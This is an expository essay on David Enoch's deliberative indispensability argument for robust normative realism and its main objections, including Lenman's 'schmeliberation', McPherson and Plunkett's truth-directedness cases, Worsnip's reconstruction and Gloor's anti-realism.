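# Enoch's deliberative indispensability argument for moral realism, its critics, and the claim that superintelligence would find moral truth

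## What is Enoch's argument, and what is it meant to prove?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone wants, feels or endorses. On this view, slavery was wrong even in places where nearly everyone approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny that there are such independent moral truths. Some think that moral talk expresses attitudes, and others think that moral truth varies with the attitudes of a person or a society. Still others, called error theorists, think that ordinary moral claims presuppose independent moral facts and that there are none. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is rather than which acts are right.

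David Enoch, professor of the philosophy of law at the University of Oxford since 2023, defends an especially strong form of realism, which he calls robust realism. It covers all normative truths, not just moral ones. A normative truth is any truth about what one has reason to do or believe, or ought to do or believe. For example, it is a normative truth, but not a moral one, that a person with a headache has reason to take an aspirin. Enoch thinks that some normative truths are irreducible, meaning that they are not identical with, or made up of, facts of the kind the sciences study. He also thinks that they do not depend on our attitudes, and that we discover them rather than create them.

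Other realists make weaker metaphysical claims than Enoch does. A naturalist might say that rightness is simply the property of satisfying as many preferences as possible, which would make it a fact like any other. Quietists accept moral truths but deny that this commits them to any metaphysical claims. Enoch rejects both views. In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine 3:AM, he called his position "shameless realism" and said that if we cannot have it, we should accept error theory.

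Enoch first worked out his main argument for robust realism in his doctoral dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), and then published it as a paper, *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007). The fullest version is in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), where he presents it as one of two positive arguments for the view.

### Harman's challenge

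One worry about moral realism is that we have no reason to believe in facts that no science needs. Gilbert Harman gave this worry its best-known form in 1977 with two examples, which Schechter discusses in detail in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*. In the first, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and at once believes that a proton is there. The best explanation of her belief includes the proton, which disturbed the vapour, which scattered light into her eye. In the second, someone sees children setting fire to a cat and at once believes that they are doing wrong. The onlooker's psychology and upbringing explain this belief, and adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing further.

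Harman's examples rely on a common account of why we may believe in protons even though nobody sees them. On this account, we believe in them by inference to the best explanation, which means believing a claim because it best explains what we have observed. Harman's challenge depends on something like the converse, that we are not justified in believing in a supposed fact if it has no place in the best explanation of our observations. Schechter gives a more careful version. If we have good reason to think that the best explanation of our whole body of evidence does not involve facts of a certain kind, and that the evidence does not itself entail them, then we lose whatever justification we started with for believing in them.

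Some realists answer that moral facts do explain things. One of Nicholas Sturgeon's examples is Hitler's depravity, which we readily cite to explain what Hitler did. This reply does not suit a robust realist, who holds that moral facts are not natural facts. Such facts presumably do not cause natural events, and Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania can fully explain what he did.

Enoch concedes that we can explain the world without irreducibly normative truths. As Faraci (2012) points out in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch also accepts that a theory should not contain redundant parts. But he rejects the assumption that whatever explains nothing is redundant, because explaining the world is not our only project.

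### The model from mathematics

Enoch models his reply on an argument from the philosophy of mathematics. Numbers, too, are odd things to believe in, since nobody can see or touch them. The usual defence, which *The Enhanced Enhanced Indispensability Argument* (2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that our best scientific theories refer to mathematical objects and could not do without them. If we believe the theories, we should believe in the objects too. Paseau and Baker, introducing the argument, find it striking that the justification for mathematics comes from outside mathematics, from the success of physics and biology.

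Enoch borrows Quine's inference from "we cannot do without it" to "we may believe in it". Numbers are indispensable for explaining the world, and Enoch argues that irreducibly normative truths are indispensable for deciding what to do. Quine's version relied on holism, the view that evidence supports a scientific theory as a whole, including its mathematics. In a later chapter, *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, Enoch stressed that his argument does not need this premise.

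### The four steps

The book contains a short schematic version, which Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, takes as his text. In slightly plainer words it runs:

1. If something is instrumentally indispensable to a project that is itself intrinsically indispensable, this gives us epistemic justification for believing that the thing exists.
2. Deliberation is an intrinsically indispensable project.
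3. Irreducibly normative truths are instrumentally indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we have epistemic justification for believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But nearly every phrase in it is technical.

Enoch wants to show that we have epistemic justification for believing in normative truths. Epistemic justification makes a belief reasonable regardless of whether holding it benefits us. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the moon is hollow, you gain a practical reason to believe it but no epistemic justification. Showing only that believing in normative truths is good for us would be much less interesting.

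A project is intrinsically indispensable, or "rationally non-optional" as Enoch also puts it, if it is not rationally acceptable to give it up. This definition is openly normative, and McPherson and Plunkett observe in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification* that in this respect Enoch's book, *Taking Morality Seriously*, improves on his 2007 paper. Being stuck with a project is not enough, because a designer could doom creatures to pursue something worthless, and it is hard to see why the needs of that pursuit should justify them in believing anything. Enoch says rather little about why deliberation qualifies. He holds that some deliberation is mandatory for us because we are essentially deliberative creatures, an account Sepielli calls sketchy in a review of the book.

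Something is instrumentally indispensable to a project if removing it would destroy, or at least greatly weaken, whatever reason we had to engage in the project. This is narrower than being necessary for the project. Science would be impossible without sleep, but Enoch counts sleep as a mere enabling condition, because scientists who couldn't sleep would still have their reason for doing science, which is to understand the world. By contrast, a scientist who came to think that even the best explanations are no guide to what exists would lose her reason for looking for explanations.

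### Law, philosophy and a box of cereal

Deliberation, in Enoch's sense, is thinking about what to do with the aim of making the choice that makes most sense. His central example is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. Lenman, a critic, quotes the key passages in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* (2014) and contrasts deliberation with taking one pack of Kellogg's Mini-Wheats from the dozens on a supermarket shelf.

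In the career example, a student lists what bears on her decision. Law pays better and the jobs are easier to find, but she has a gift for philosophy, and contracts bore her. She then asks which it makes most sense for her to do. In asking this, she treats the question as having better and worse answers, and as one she could get wrong. That is why she goes back over the list, and why she would not accept "whichever I happen to say" as an answer.

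The shopper does none of this. She knows that the packs are alike and that nothing favours one over another, so she grabs one. Enoch calls this picking, as opposed to choosing. If the student became convinced that nothing counted in favour of either career, she could still end up a lawyer, but only by picking, like the shopper. Knut Olav Skarsaune, in a book review for the journal *Utilitas*, gives a slightly weaker and probably more accurate version of the requirement. He says that to deliberate between two options, you must believe that there are, or at least may be, reasons to take one over the other.

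By trying to find out what she has most reason to do, the student implicitly assumes that there are reasons to find, even if she has never heard of metaethics. So she makes the supposed commitment to normative truth when she asks the question, before she has settled on any answer.

Enoch argues that a deliberator makes a normative judgement even when she lets her desires decide. Suppose she wants both money and interesting work. A critic might say that the stronger desire can settle the choice without any such judgement. Enoch answers that someone who is deliberating knows that her desires are merely her desires, and can ask whether her wish for a large salary deserves much weight. If she lets that wish settle the matter, he thinks she has already judged that acting on it makes most sense.

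Even if all this is right, it shows only that there are normative truths of some kind, while premise 3 is about irreducible ones. *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, by Björnsson and Francén Olinder, describes how Enoch argues for the stronger claim. He claims that only a normative truth can answer a normative question, and that deliberation would lose much of its appeal if we came to see the answers as depending on our own attitudes. He then argues against the remaining rival views one at a time. Against naturalism, he relies mostly on the thought that normative facts are just too different from natural ones. His argument therefore depends a good deal on ruling out alternatives, and critics dispute whether deliberation needs irreducible normative truths at all.

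### Why needing something might justify believing in it

Even if deliberation does carry the commitment, why should that commitment justify a belief? People are committed to many things that turn out to be false.

Enoch's answer draws on joint work with Joshua Schechter about a more general puzzle. Some of our belief-forming methods are basic, meaning that we rely on them without first justifying them by another method. Perception, memory and inference to the best explanation are plausible examples. Any attempt to show that perception is reliable will eventually use something we learned by perceiving. But some methods are not acceptable as basic, such as wishful thinking or "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation", a rule that Enoch and Schechter invent in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*. They think it very implausible that the good methods are good as a matter of brute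 fact. The difference also cannot be that we have a justified belief that the good methods are reliable, because a small child may trust her eyes without any opinion about their reliability, and such an opinion would itself need justifying by some method.

Their proposal is that what the good methods share is the part they play in projects we may not drop. A thinker is justified in using a method as basic if there is a project she is rationally required to engage in, and two conditions hold:

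- she can succeed in the project by using the method;
- she cannot succeed in it if the method is ineffective.

Enoch and Schechter illustrate the idea with a parable from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains feels a trail with his stick. He does not know whether it leads to safety or over a precipice, but he is right to follow it because it is his only possible way out. Enoch and Schechter recognize that he is justified only in the practical sense. They claim that something similar holds for belief. Using a method without evidence that it works is normally irresponsible, but not when the method is basic and a project we are required to pursue would fail if the method did not work.

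Inference to the best explanation is one example. We use it to make sense of the world, a project that requires only everyday inquiry, not amateur science. A person who never inquired into her surroundings would be less than fully rational. We can perhaps succeed at this project by using inference to the best explanation, and if that method were hopeless, its close relatives would be hopeless too for minds like ours. Since both conditions hold, we may use it. Mystical contemplation might make everything clear in some remote possible world, but Enoch and Schechter set such worlds aside because they have no bearing on what we can actually do.

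The same reasoning applies to perception, where the project is finding one's way around well enough to act. This requires perceiving the things that matter fairly well, but not infallibility or good eyesight for very distant objects. If the senses were not good enough even for that, nothing else could make the project succeed.

The account also extends to normative intuitions, our unargued sense of what counts in favour of what. The suggestion is that deliberating about what to do is a required project, and that it can succeed only if we have some way of coming to know normative truths. For creatures like us, that is possible only if our intuitions are at least reasonably reliable. So, on this account, we are justified in relying on them, or on some privileged part of them.

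Enoch calls this account a vindication, because it explains why certain methods deserve their standing and puts them in a good light. It doesn't show that the methods work, and the blind man's path may still end at a cliff. Enoch then uses the account against his opponents. People who believe in electrons because our best explanations include them are relying on a method whose standing comes from a project we are not free to give up. Deliberation is also such a project, so anyone who accepts the argument for electrons but rejects the one for normative truths must explain the difference. Several critics think they can. Some deny that this kind of need can give a belief any epistemic support, and Worsnip points out that the principle concerns methods of forming beliefs, whereas premise 1 concerns the things believed in.

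### How far the conclusion reaches

Enoch's argument concludes that we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths, which is weaker than concluding that there are such truths. The justification is also defeasible, meaning that good enough reasons on the other side could outweigh it. For example, my memory of locking the door justifies me in thinking it is locked until I find it open. Enoch therefore spends four chapters of the book on objections. He does not expect a conclusive argument for any theory in this area, and proposes to compare theories by adding up each one's "plausibility points".

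The conclusion also doesn't specify which normative truths there are. Enoch draws a parallel with science, where explanation strictly requires only that there be whatever our best explanations turn out to refer to. The belief in electrons comes later, from physics, and stays open to revision. Similarly, the student needs there to be reasons bearing on her choice, but the argument doesn't establish whether they favour law.

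The indispensability argument concerns normative truths in general, not just moral ones. To reach morality, Enoch's book adds a separate argument about conflicts. If two friends want to spend the evening differently, one at tennis and one at the cinema, they ought to settle it impartially, perhaps by tossing a coin. But a researcher who rightly objects to a cheaper experiment because it makes animals suffer is entitled to stand her ground. Enoch infers that moral judgements are not mere preferences. He does not claim that the two arguments together entail robust realism about morality, only that anyone who accepts both has little motivation left to hold another view.

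## Does deliberation need irreducibly normative truths?

Enoch needs deliberation to be a project that we cannot reasonably give up and that requires irreducibly normative truths. He admits in the book that these two demands are in tension. If deliberating is just working out what to do, giving it up hardly seems reasonable, but it is unclear why it would require irreducibly normative truths. If it means searching for an answer that holds whatever we happen to care about, it very likely does require them, but a person might reasonably decline to search. Lenman quotes this passage and argues that Enoch never finds the intermediate account of deliberation he is looking for.

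Skarsaune illustrates this difficulty in his *Book review* by distinguishing two kinds of deliberation. Everyday Deliberation is about ordinary questions such as "Should I keep working or go home?". Nagelian Deliberation, named after the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is about what is worth pursuing, for example whether I should care more about my children's happiness than about my own. Skarsaune suspects that we cannot reasonably give up the everyday kind but may not need normative beliefs for it, while the Nagelian kind needs normative beliefs but is optional.

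His example is a business tycoon who thinks only about which deal will make the most money. Enoch's reply to anyone who reasons "I want money, so I'll take this deal" is that she has already judged her desire worth acting on. But the tycoon never thinks about his desire for money, even though it makes him act on whatever answer he reaches.

### Why we may not stop

Enoch also has to explain what is wrong with giving up deliberation. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he relied on the fact that we can't stop deliberating. As McPherson and Plunkett point out, this exposed him to an objection he had raised a year earlier against constitutivists, who try to derive what we ought to do from what it takes to be an agent. Enoch had asked why anyone should be an agent rather than a "schmagent", a creature much like an agent but without the commitments that supposedly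 come with agency. Being unable to stop being an agent, or to stop deliberating, doesn't explain why anyone should continue.

So in the 2011 book Enoch says instead that giving up deliberation is not rationally acceptable. Faraci wonders whether this solves the problem. If Enoch may call deliberation rationally non-optional, perhaps constitutivists may say the same about agency, which would answer his objection to them. If they may not, because resting normative truths on a normative truth would be circular, then perhaps Enoch may not either.

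Faraci says that this is not a fully thought-out objection, and it does seem weaker against Enoch than against his opponents. Constitutivists can't start with a normative truth because they want to explain where such truths come from, whereas Enoch only wants to justify believing in them. Still, someone who doubts that there are any normative truths has no reason to grant Enoch this premise. Enoch does little to argue for it and admits in a footnote that he doesn't know what more to say.

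### Schmeliberation

In Lenman's own example of deliberation, he is driving to Scotland on Christmas Day, when only a few petrol stations will be open, and the food they sell is not very nice. He has bread and some chicken that needs using up, so he should make sandwiches before he leaves. He doubts that he has to believe in robust normative truths to make sense of this reasoning.

Lenman invents the word "schmeliberation", echoing Enoch's "schmagent". People who schmeliberate try to do well by the standards of their deepest concerns, such as love, security, justice and country air, and don't care whether any normative truths of Enoch's kind lie behind those concerns. Lenman argues that schmeliberation can succeed or fail. A student who chooses her career badly may end up poor, bored or miserable, and she can't prevent this by declaring that she chose well. He also argues that schmeliberating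 feels just like deliberating. Enoch relies heavily on the difference between choosing a career and grabbing a box of cereal, but schmeliberating about a career doesn't feel like grabbing cereal either. If Lenman is right, we can't tell from the experience which of the two we are doing.

Enoch would object that choices guided only by desires are ultimately arbitrary. Lenman answers by comparing two people who turn on a radio. Radio Man, a character from the philosopher Warren Quinn, has a brute urge to turn on radios, unconnected to anything else he wants. Albert turns on his radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor. He loves the piece, has a free hour and no pressing duties, and thinks such enjoyment belongs in the life he wants to lead. For Lenman, Radio Man's act is arbitrary but Albert's is not, because Albert can criticise each of his thousands of desires in the light of the others.

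A realist can reply that Albert's concerns as a whole are still arbitrary, since he might have had different ones. Lenman accepts that they are contingent but denies that this matters, because we can still do better or worse by a standard we merely happen to have.

Lenman also imagines that Enoch reads his critics and stops believing in robust realism. Enoch might despair for a while, but he would still care about his family, his unfinished book and justice, and he would go on thinking about how to serve them. This prediction is very plausible. But Enoch's premise is about our reason for deliberating, not whether we would continue. A former believer may keep saying grace before meals without showing that saying grace never depended on believing in God. To reach his conclusion, Lenman also has to claim that caring about one's family is reason enough to think about how to help them.

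Enoch's *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (2014) replies to Lenman and three other critics in the same issue of *Philosophical Studies*. In the book *Taking Morality Seriously*, the closest Enoch comes to answering schmeliberation is his remark that a deliberator knows her desires are merely her desires. Lenman thinks this misdescribes the deliberator's thought. On his view, when we talk about reasons we express the desires we endorse rather than report them. A man who thinks about how to help his daughter is thinking about her, not about his wish to help her.

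### Constraints that we don't control

Enoch says that when we deliberate, we try to discover an answer, not to create one. Björnsson and Francén Olinder agree, but they think this commits us to much less than he supposes. Suppose the law student will not consider any career that would leave her unable to pay her rent. Whether philosophy meets this constraint depends on salaries and rents, not on what she thinks while deliberating, so she can get the answer wrong. Yet nothing about salaries and rents is irreducibly normative. Björnsson and Francén Olinder ask why she couldn't rationally put all her questions in this form.

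Enoch answers that deliberation loses much of its appeal once we see normativity as depending on our attitudes. Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply that accepting a rule can be an attitude even if the rule's content doesn't mention one. The rule "maximise total happiness" doesn't mention an attitude, unlike the rule "maximise total happiness as long as you care about everyone's happiness". Someone who accepts the first rule will think that it applies even to situations in which she has stopped caring. Her acceptance would still be an attitude if the rule were one of Enoch's robust truths, since she would have to treat it as a constraint before it could guide her.

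McPherson and Plunkett recognise that some people find deliberation less appealing once they think of its constraints as ones that we ourselves endorse, but doubt that this reaction would survive a clear account of what depends on us. A reader who wants more than attitudes still need not accept Enoch's irreducibly normative truths. McPherson and Plunkett especially doubt that deliberation needs more than a naturalistic realism, on which moral facts are natural facts that explain things.

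### Normative concepts and normative truths

The best recent defence of Enoch's side, Hambly's *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, covers only part of what Enoch needs. Hambly argues that nobody can deliberate about what to do without using normative concepts, such as the concept of a reason. He rests his case on what he calls the Reasons Claim, that when we deliberate we bring to mind and weigh what we take to be reasons. He also considers a stronger thesis, on which deliberating about whether to do something always means deliberating about whether one ought to do it.

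One of Hambly's arguments uses two lists. The first contains everything you think bears on whether you ought to eat at a certain restaurant, such as its low prices and nearby location. The second is for anything that bears on whether to eat there but does not belong on the first. Hambly thinks you won't find anything to put on the second list. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein claims that we can weigh such considerations without any normative concepts, but Hambly replies that Silverstein never explains what the weighing would then involve.

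He adds that we can't settle a question by just any method. Nobody can decide between law and philosophy by asking what Napoleon would do in their place, because nobody thinks the answer is relevant. Hambly argues that because relevance here is a normative notion, to treat a fact as relevant is to treat it as a reason. He can apply this to Skarsaune's tycoon, who looks at the profits of each deal and ignores the number of letters in each company's name, presumably because he takes profit to count in favour of a deal.

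A critic could answer that the tycoon attends to profit because he wants money, without making any judgement. Hambly replies that deliberators can step back from their desires, and that without this capacity we could reason only about how to satisfy whichever desire is strongest at the moment. Skarsaune could accept this and say that such reasoning is the only kind we cannot give up, which brings back the difficulty about thick and thin deliberation.

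Hambly's exchange with Stan Husi is closer to Lenman's topic. Husi thinks there are truths about what various norms require, but that no norm has real authority, just as a rule that you must touch your nose whenever you take a step has none. He thinks we can still deliberate using the norms we are committed to. Hambly asks what this commitment is. If it is only a desire to follow the norm, a deliberator can ask whether that desire gives her a reason. If it is something more, Husi has to explain it without bringing back the authority he denies.

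Even if Hambly is right, he has shown something about how we think, while Enoch's premise is about what exists. Hambly concludes only that normative thought is psychologically inescapable, and he allows that it may be an illusion in which we are trapped. Some optical illusions persist in this way, as when two lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. Hambly also notes that his thesis is central both to Enoch's argument and to the work of Allan Gibbard, who thinks that normative judgements express plans. The thesis therefore can't by itself decide between their views.

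In *Non-Optional Projects*, Baker (2016) compares Enoch's argument with the mathematical indispensability argument on which it is modelled. He finds it more plausible that all practical deliberation needs normative entities than that all scientific theorising needs mathematical ones. This is easy to accept about normative concepts but much less obvious about irreducibly normative truths.

### Whether knowing what we ought to do settles what to do

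Enoch writes that normative facts are for deliberating and deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, doubts that any facts could serve this purpose. He asks us to suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we ought-twin not to, where ought-twin is a different property. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to follow. It doesn't help to add that we ought to follow what we ought to do, because we also ought-twin to follow what we ought-twin to do.

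Perhaps "ought" picks out a more natural property than its twin does, one that marks a deeper division in reality. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. If one community's word "tasty" happened to track a single chemical element, the community would not have better taste in food as a result.

A realist might also deny that there is any gap, and say that knowing what one ought to do just is settling the matter. Clarke-Doane replies that if this "settling" is one more fact, it has a twin too, and if it is a practical commitment, then something other than knowledge settles the question. Many realists will find this too quick, since ought-twin has no hold on anyone, and a person who sincerely believes that she ought to do something doesn't seem to face a further choice about whether to consult its twin. But they then have to explain what the hold of "ought" consists in, which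 is hard to do without mentioning our attitudes.

This argument would not refute Enoch even if it succeeded, because something can be indispensable without being sufficient, as flour is for bread. But Clarke-Doane also suggests that normative knowledge may not be necessary. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. Someone who stopped to check whether it would be good would have what Bernard Williams called "one thought too many".

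Hambly could agree that we don't stop to check, because on his view we can take the child's danger as a reason without explicitly judging that it is one. The remaining dispute is whether taking something as a reason involves a belief about a normative fact, as Enoch's argument requires, or only a readiness to act for that reason.

### Gloor's alternative

Enoch can still fairly ask all these critics what serious thinking about ethics would look like without irreducibly normative truths. Lukas Gloor (2020) gives an unusually full answer in *Sequence on moral anti-realism*, a series of nine posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that he finished in 2022. He argues against what he calls "moral realism worthy of the name", meaning the versions that would matter most to people's lives if they were correct.

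Gloor doubts that irreducible normativity is a meaningful concept. He imagines "super-reasons", real properties that make certain actions ones we ought to do, although we have no idea which actions have them. For all we know, we have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday. It is hard to see why anyone should care about super-reasons, or how anyone could act on them.

Realists will say they do know some of the actions and attitudes we have reason to adopt. Derek Parfit's example was that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. Gloor replies that almost everyone, including anti-realists, already accepts such principles, so calling them normative truths changes only the label. To add something, realism must also give answers on disputed matters such as abortion, and realists then have to say what makes one disputed principle correct and another incorrect.

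Gloor thinks that uncontroversial examples can't do this. Two children who learn the word "game" from different examples may disagree about a new case, and no further fact determines which of them is right. By contrast, someone who knows a little chemistry can use the formula H2O to sort snowflakes from dry ice. Gloor concludes that realists need something like that formula in ethics, namely a specific moral theory whose principles clearly stand out from the alternatives.

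This seems too demanding as a general rule about meaning. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its formula. But they drank it and swam in it, and robust realists can't claim any similar contact with normative truths, which they think cause nothing. Enoch offers an account of how our words refer to these truths, extending his evolutionary explanation of moral knowledge, but Lenman finds that account unlikely. So Gloor's argument is probably better read as a challenge to explain how the word "reason" gets its meaning than as a proof that it has none.

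Gloor proposes that we treat morality as a matter of what sort of people we want to be and what we want to live for. Peter Singer argued that if we ought to save a child drowning in front of us, we also ought to help distant children by donating. Gloor thinks this argument loses no force if we restate it without obligations. Most of us want to be the sort of person who would save the drowning child, and on reflection we may find that this also gives us a motive to help children overseas. Someone moved enough by such arguments may adopt utilitarianism as a personal life goal. Gloor thinks a goal she has chosen freely won't alienate her from her own projects as an external demand might.

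The account has a drawback, which Gloor accepts. If someone's choices are outrageous but consistent with everything they care about, we can oppose them, but we can't say they have made an error of reasoning.

Gloor also answers a wager in favour of realism. The wager is roughly that irreducible normativity may be unlikely, but nothing matters if it is not real, so we lose nothing by acting as if it were. Gloor replies that most people do have something to lose. A woman who cares about reducing suffering would still care about it if she became an anti-realist, and she would lose something that matters to her if she gave up that work for something she thinks improbable. The wager has force only for people who feel that nothing could matter without irreducible normativity, an attitude he calls metaethical fanaticism.

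This wager gives us at most a practical reason to act as if realism were true, and someone could accept it while thinking realism very improbable. Enoch instead tries to show that we are epistemically justified in believing that realism is true. But both arguments assume that our choices would lose much of their point without irreducibly normative truths, so anyone whom Gloor and Lenman persuade to reject that assumption will reject both the wager and Enoch's third premise.

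Gloor never mentions Enoch in his case against irreducible normativity, which he directs mainly at Parfit and Russ Shafer-Landau. He also concedes that he has not refuted every version of the view. Parfit compared the defenders of rival moral theories to people climbing the same mountain from different sides, and Gloor thinks realism of this kind may escape his main criticism because it says something about what the normative truths are. He suspects it succeeds or fails together with naturalism. Enoch could not easily use the same defense, because he rejects naturalism and his indispensability argument leaves open which normative truths there are.

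## Would needing such truths justify believing in them?

Even if deliberation needs irreducibly normative truths, there might be none. A sailor adrift needs land to be near, but his need is not evidence that it is. To close this gap, Enoch relies on his first premise, that we are epistemically justified in believing something exists if a project we must not give up cannot do without it.

McPherson and Plunkett object that this kind of need is the wrong sort of thing to justify a belief. In a 2014 draft, they imagine a woman, Hallie, who has taken a drug that lets her form beliefs at will. A tone-deaf demon sings to her and threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. Hallie has a strong moral reason to form the belief but no evidence that it is true. In a later version, Hallie is the singer and must go on believing that she sounds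 like Steve Perry of Journey.

Enoch can agree, but McPherson and Plunkett ask why the demon's threat doesn't justify belief, and whether the needs of deliberation fail for the same reason. They argue that the threat fails because it has no connection with how the demon actually sings. They generalize this into a requirement they call Truth-Directedness. If a method is a source of basic justification, this must be partly because of some positive connection between the method and the truth of the beliefs it governs.

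McPherson and Plunkett deliberately leave open how an acceptable method must be connected to truth. Some philosophers will say that the method must usually produce true beliefs, and others that using it must be part of pursuing the truth responsibly. But McPherson and Plunkett require the connection to help explain why the method is acceptable. A theory on which a method is acceptable because God commands us to use it would fail this requirement even if God commanded only reliable methods, because it bases the method's acceptability on the command and not on the reliability. McPherson and Plunkett think Enoch's account fails in the same way, because it bases the method's acceptability on our need for it.

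### Sparky, Declan and Marjorie

Three imaginary cases support the requirement. In the first, Sparky is an artificial intelligence that has real beliefs and receives everything Sally's senses take in throughout her life. It remembers and reasons exactly as well as she does. It also thinks about ethics as she does, trusting the same testimony and finding the same thought experiments convincing. But Sparky can't deliberate about what to do. Since only Sally has a project that needs normative truths, Enoch's account seems to give her a justification for believing in them that Sparky lacks. McPherson and Plunkett find this very odd, because Sally and Sparky share nearly all their evidence. Only Sally remembers deliberating, but it is hard to see how those memories could bear on whether there are normative truths.

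Enoch could accept this result. He already thinks that what a creature may rely on depends on its capacities, and a god who grasped all of reality directly would not need eyes. But suppose Sally could talk to Sparky. If she told it that she had seen a cup it missed, she would give it a reason to believe in the cup. Telling it that she needs normative truths would not give it a reason to believe in them, which suggests that her need was never a sign that they exist.

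The second case is about Declan, who has never thought about metaethics. A demon switches off his capacity to deliberate for a while, without his noticing, and changes nothing else. On a straightforward reading of Enoch, Declan now has less justification for believing in normative truths, and he regains it when the demon restores the capacity. By contrast, a demon who erased one of Declan's memories clearly could change what he is justified in believing, because that would remove a link with the facts. Enoch might reply that deliberation remains a required project for Declan even while he can't deliberate, as it does for someone asleep. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't help with Sparky.

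Marjorie's case is harder for Enoch. She has strong evidence that scientists intercept her decisions, so they have no effect on what she does. The evidence is misleading, because her decisions work normally and the scientists are instead tampering with her perception, memory and sense of control. Deliberating would have little point if her decisions had no chance of making a difference. So on Enoch's account she has some justification, independent of any evidence, for believing that they have one. But only evidence seems to justify beliefs about whether one thing causes another.

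Enoch can point out that the justification is defeasible, so Marjorie's evidence may outweigh it. But if her evidence were evenly balanced, her need to deliberate would still be enough to justify the belief, and that looks very much like wishful thinking.

McPherson and Plunkett allow that Enoch might find an answer to each case. But they think answering cases one by one won't succeed, because a critic can always construct another by finding something that a required project needs and that has no plausible connection with the truth. They also object that his account explains undisputed verdicts poorly. Reading tea leaves is a bad way to learn your fate, presumably because the leaves have nothing to do with it. It may also be true that no required project depends on tea leaves, but that is a much worse explanation.

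### Is deliberation a search for truth?

A defender might say that deliberation is connected with truth, because a deliberator is trying to find out what she ought to do. Enoch also has an evolutionary explanation of why our normative beliefs tend to be true. McPherson and Plunkett reply that, even so, his account would explain the standing of our deliberative commitments by our need for them. Any reliability would be incidental to that explanation, as it is on the theory about God's commands.

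This is a little quick. McPherson and Plunkett allow that a method could have the right connection with truth because we can't pursue the truth without it, and our intuitions may be our only means of pursuing normative truths. But this defence helps only if we grant that there are such truths. A treasure hunter with only one map has good reason to follow it if he is going to search, but having only one map is no evidence that there is any treasure.

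McPherson and Plunkett also don't think a different account of justification would save Enoch's principle. If good methods are those that usually produce true beliefs, a defender of the principle would have to show that believing what deliberation needs is reliable, and they see little hope of that. If good methods are those a responsible thinker would use, the defender would have to say what responsibility requires. Hallie would be acting very responsibly, in the moral sense, by believing in the demon's golden voice. The obvious way to explain why her belief would still be epistemically irresponsible is to appeal to truth again.

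Enoch challenges his critics to say why explanatory needs can justify beliefs if deliberative needs can't. They answer that the difference is a connection to truth. They don't themselves show that inference to the best explanation leads to truth, but they point out that most philosophers who try to justify the method assume they have to show this. Enoch can still reply that if all such attempts failed, belief in electrons would be no better justified than belief in reasons. That would be uncomfortable for his critics, but it wouldn't show that needing a belief to be true is evidence that it is.

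### Inference to what deliberation presupposes

Worsnip grants Enoch the whole account of basic methods and argues that the first premise still doesn't follow. Enoch never spells out how an account of methods supports a premise about the things we believe in, so Worsnip reconstructs the reasoning for the case of explanation:

1. We may use a method as basic if a project that we may not give up has no chance of success without it.
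2. Explaining the world is such a project.
3. It has no chance of success without inference to the best explanation.
4. So we may use inference to the best explanation as basic.
5. Anyone who argues from "explanation cannot do without this" to "this exists" is using inference to the best explanation.
6. If we apply a method that we may use as basic to true premises, we are justified in believing the conclusion.
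7. So we are justified in believing in whatever explanation cannot do without.

Worsnip has a minor objection to step 6, that the premises should be justified and not merely true, but he sets it aside. His main point is that the reasoning uses two separate claims about what explanation needs. The first, step 3, is that explanation needs a certain method. The second, which we must add to apply step 7 to electrons, is that explanation needs the things our best theories refer to.

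Enoch argues at length for a counterpart of the second claim, that deliberation needs normative truths. He also needs a counterpart of step 3. The method here is to infer that something exists because deliberation presupposes it, which Worsnip calls inference to a presupposition of deliberation. We don't seem to need this method in order to deliberate. A student choosing between law and philosophy thinks about salaries, talents and boredom. She doesn't argue that reasons must exist because she couldn't be deliberating otherwise. Worsnip finds no familiar example of such an inference except Enoch's own argument, which people use when they think about metaethics, not when they choose a career. Scientists, by contrast, routinely infer to the best explanation.

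Enoch could say instead that the method deliberation needs is normative reasoning, which the student does use. He suggested something like this to Worsnip in correspondence, and acknowledged that it would be a "major change" to the book's argument. Normative reasoning takes us from considerations such as salaries to verdicts about what to do, not from our needing something to its existence. If we may use it as a basic method, perhaps our ordinary normative beliefs are justified, such as the belief that boredom counts against a career. Worsnip thinks this would be an interesting result, but many anti-realists already accept it, so Enoch would need a further argument to show that these beliefs concern irreducible truths. His case for realism would then rest almost entirely on his objections to naturalism and the other rival views.

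### Free will and numbers

Free will suggests another contrast between explaining and deliberating. If a dead battery explains why a car won't start, then there is a dead battery, and nobody can sensibly accept the explanation while doubting that the battery exists. But even if nobody can deliberate without assuming libertarian free will, the power to make choices that earlier events have not settled, we might not have it. To find out, we would have to look for explanations of how people's choices come about. So deliberation does not seem to be an independent guide to what exists.

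This argument depends heavily on the word "actually." The best explanation anyone can find may be false, as when chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. And if something actually is a reason to study law, it follows just as surely that there are reasons. So we should compare what each project needs, not what follows when it succeeds. Even so, the example of free will is hard for Enoch to answer, because someone who can't help thinking of her choices as open has not thereby found evidence against determinism.

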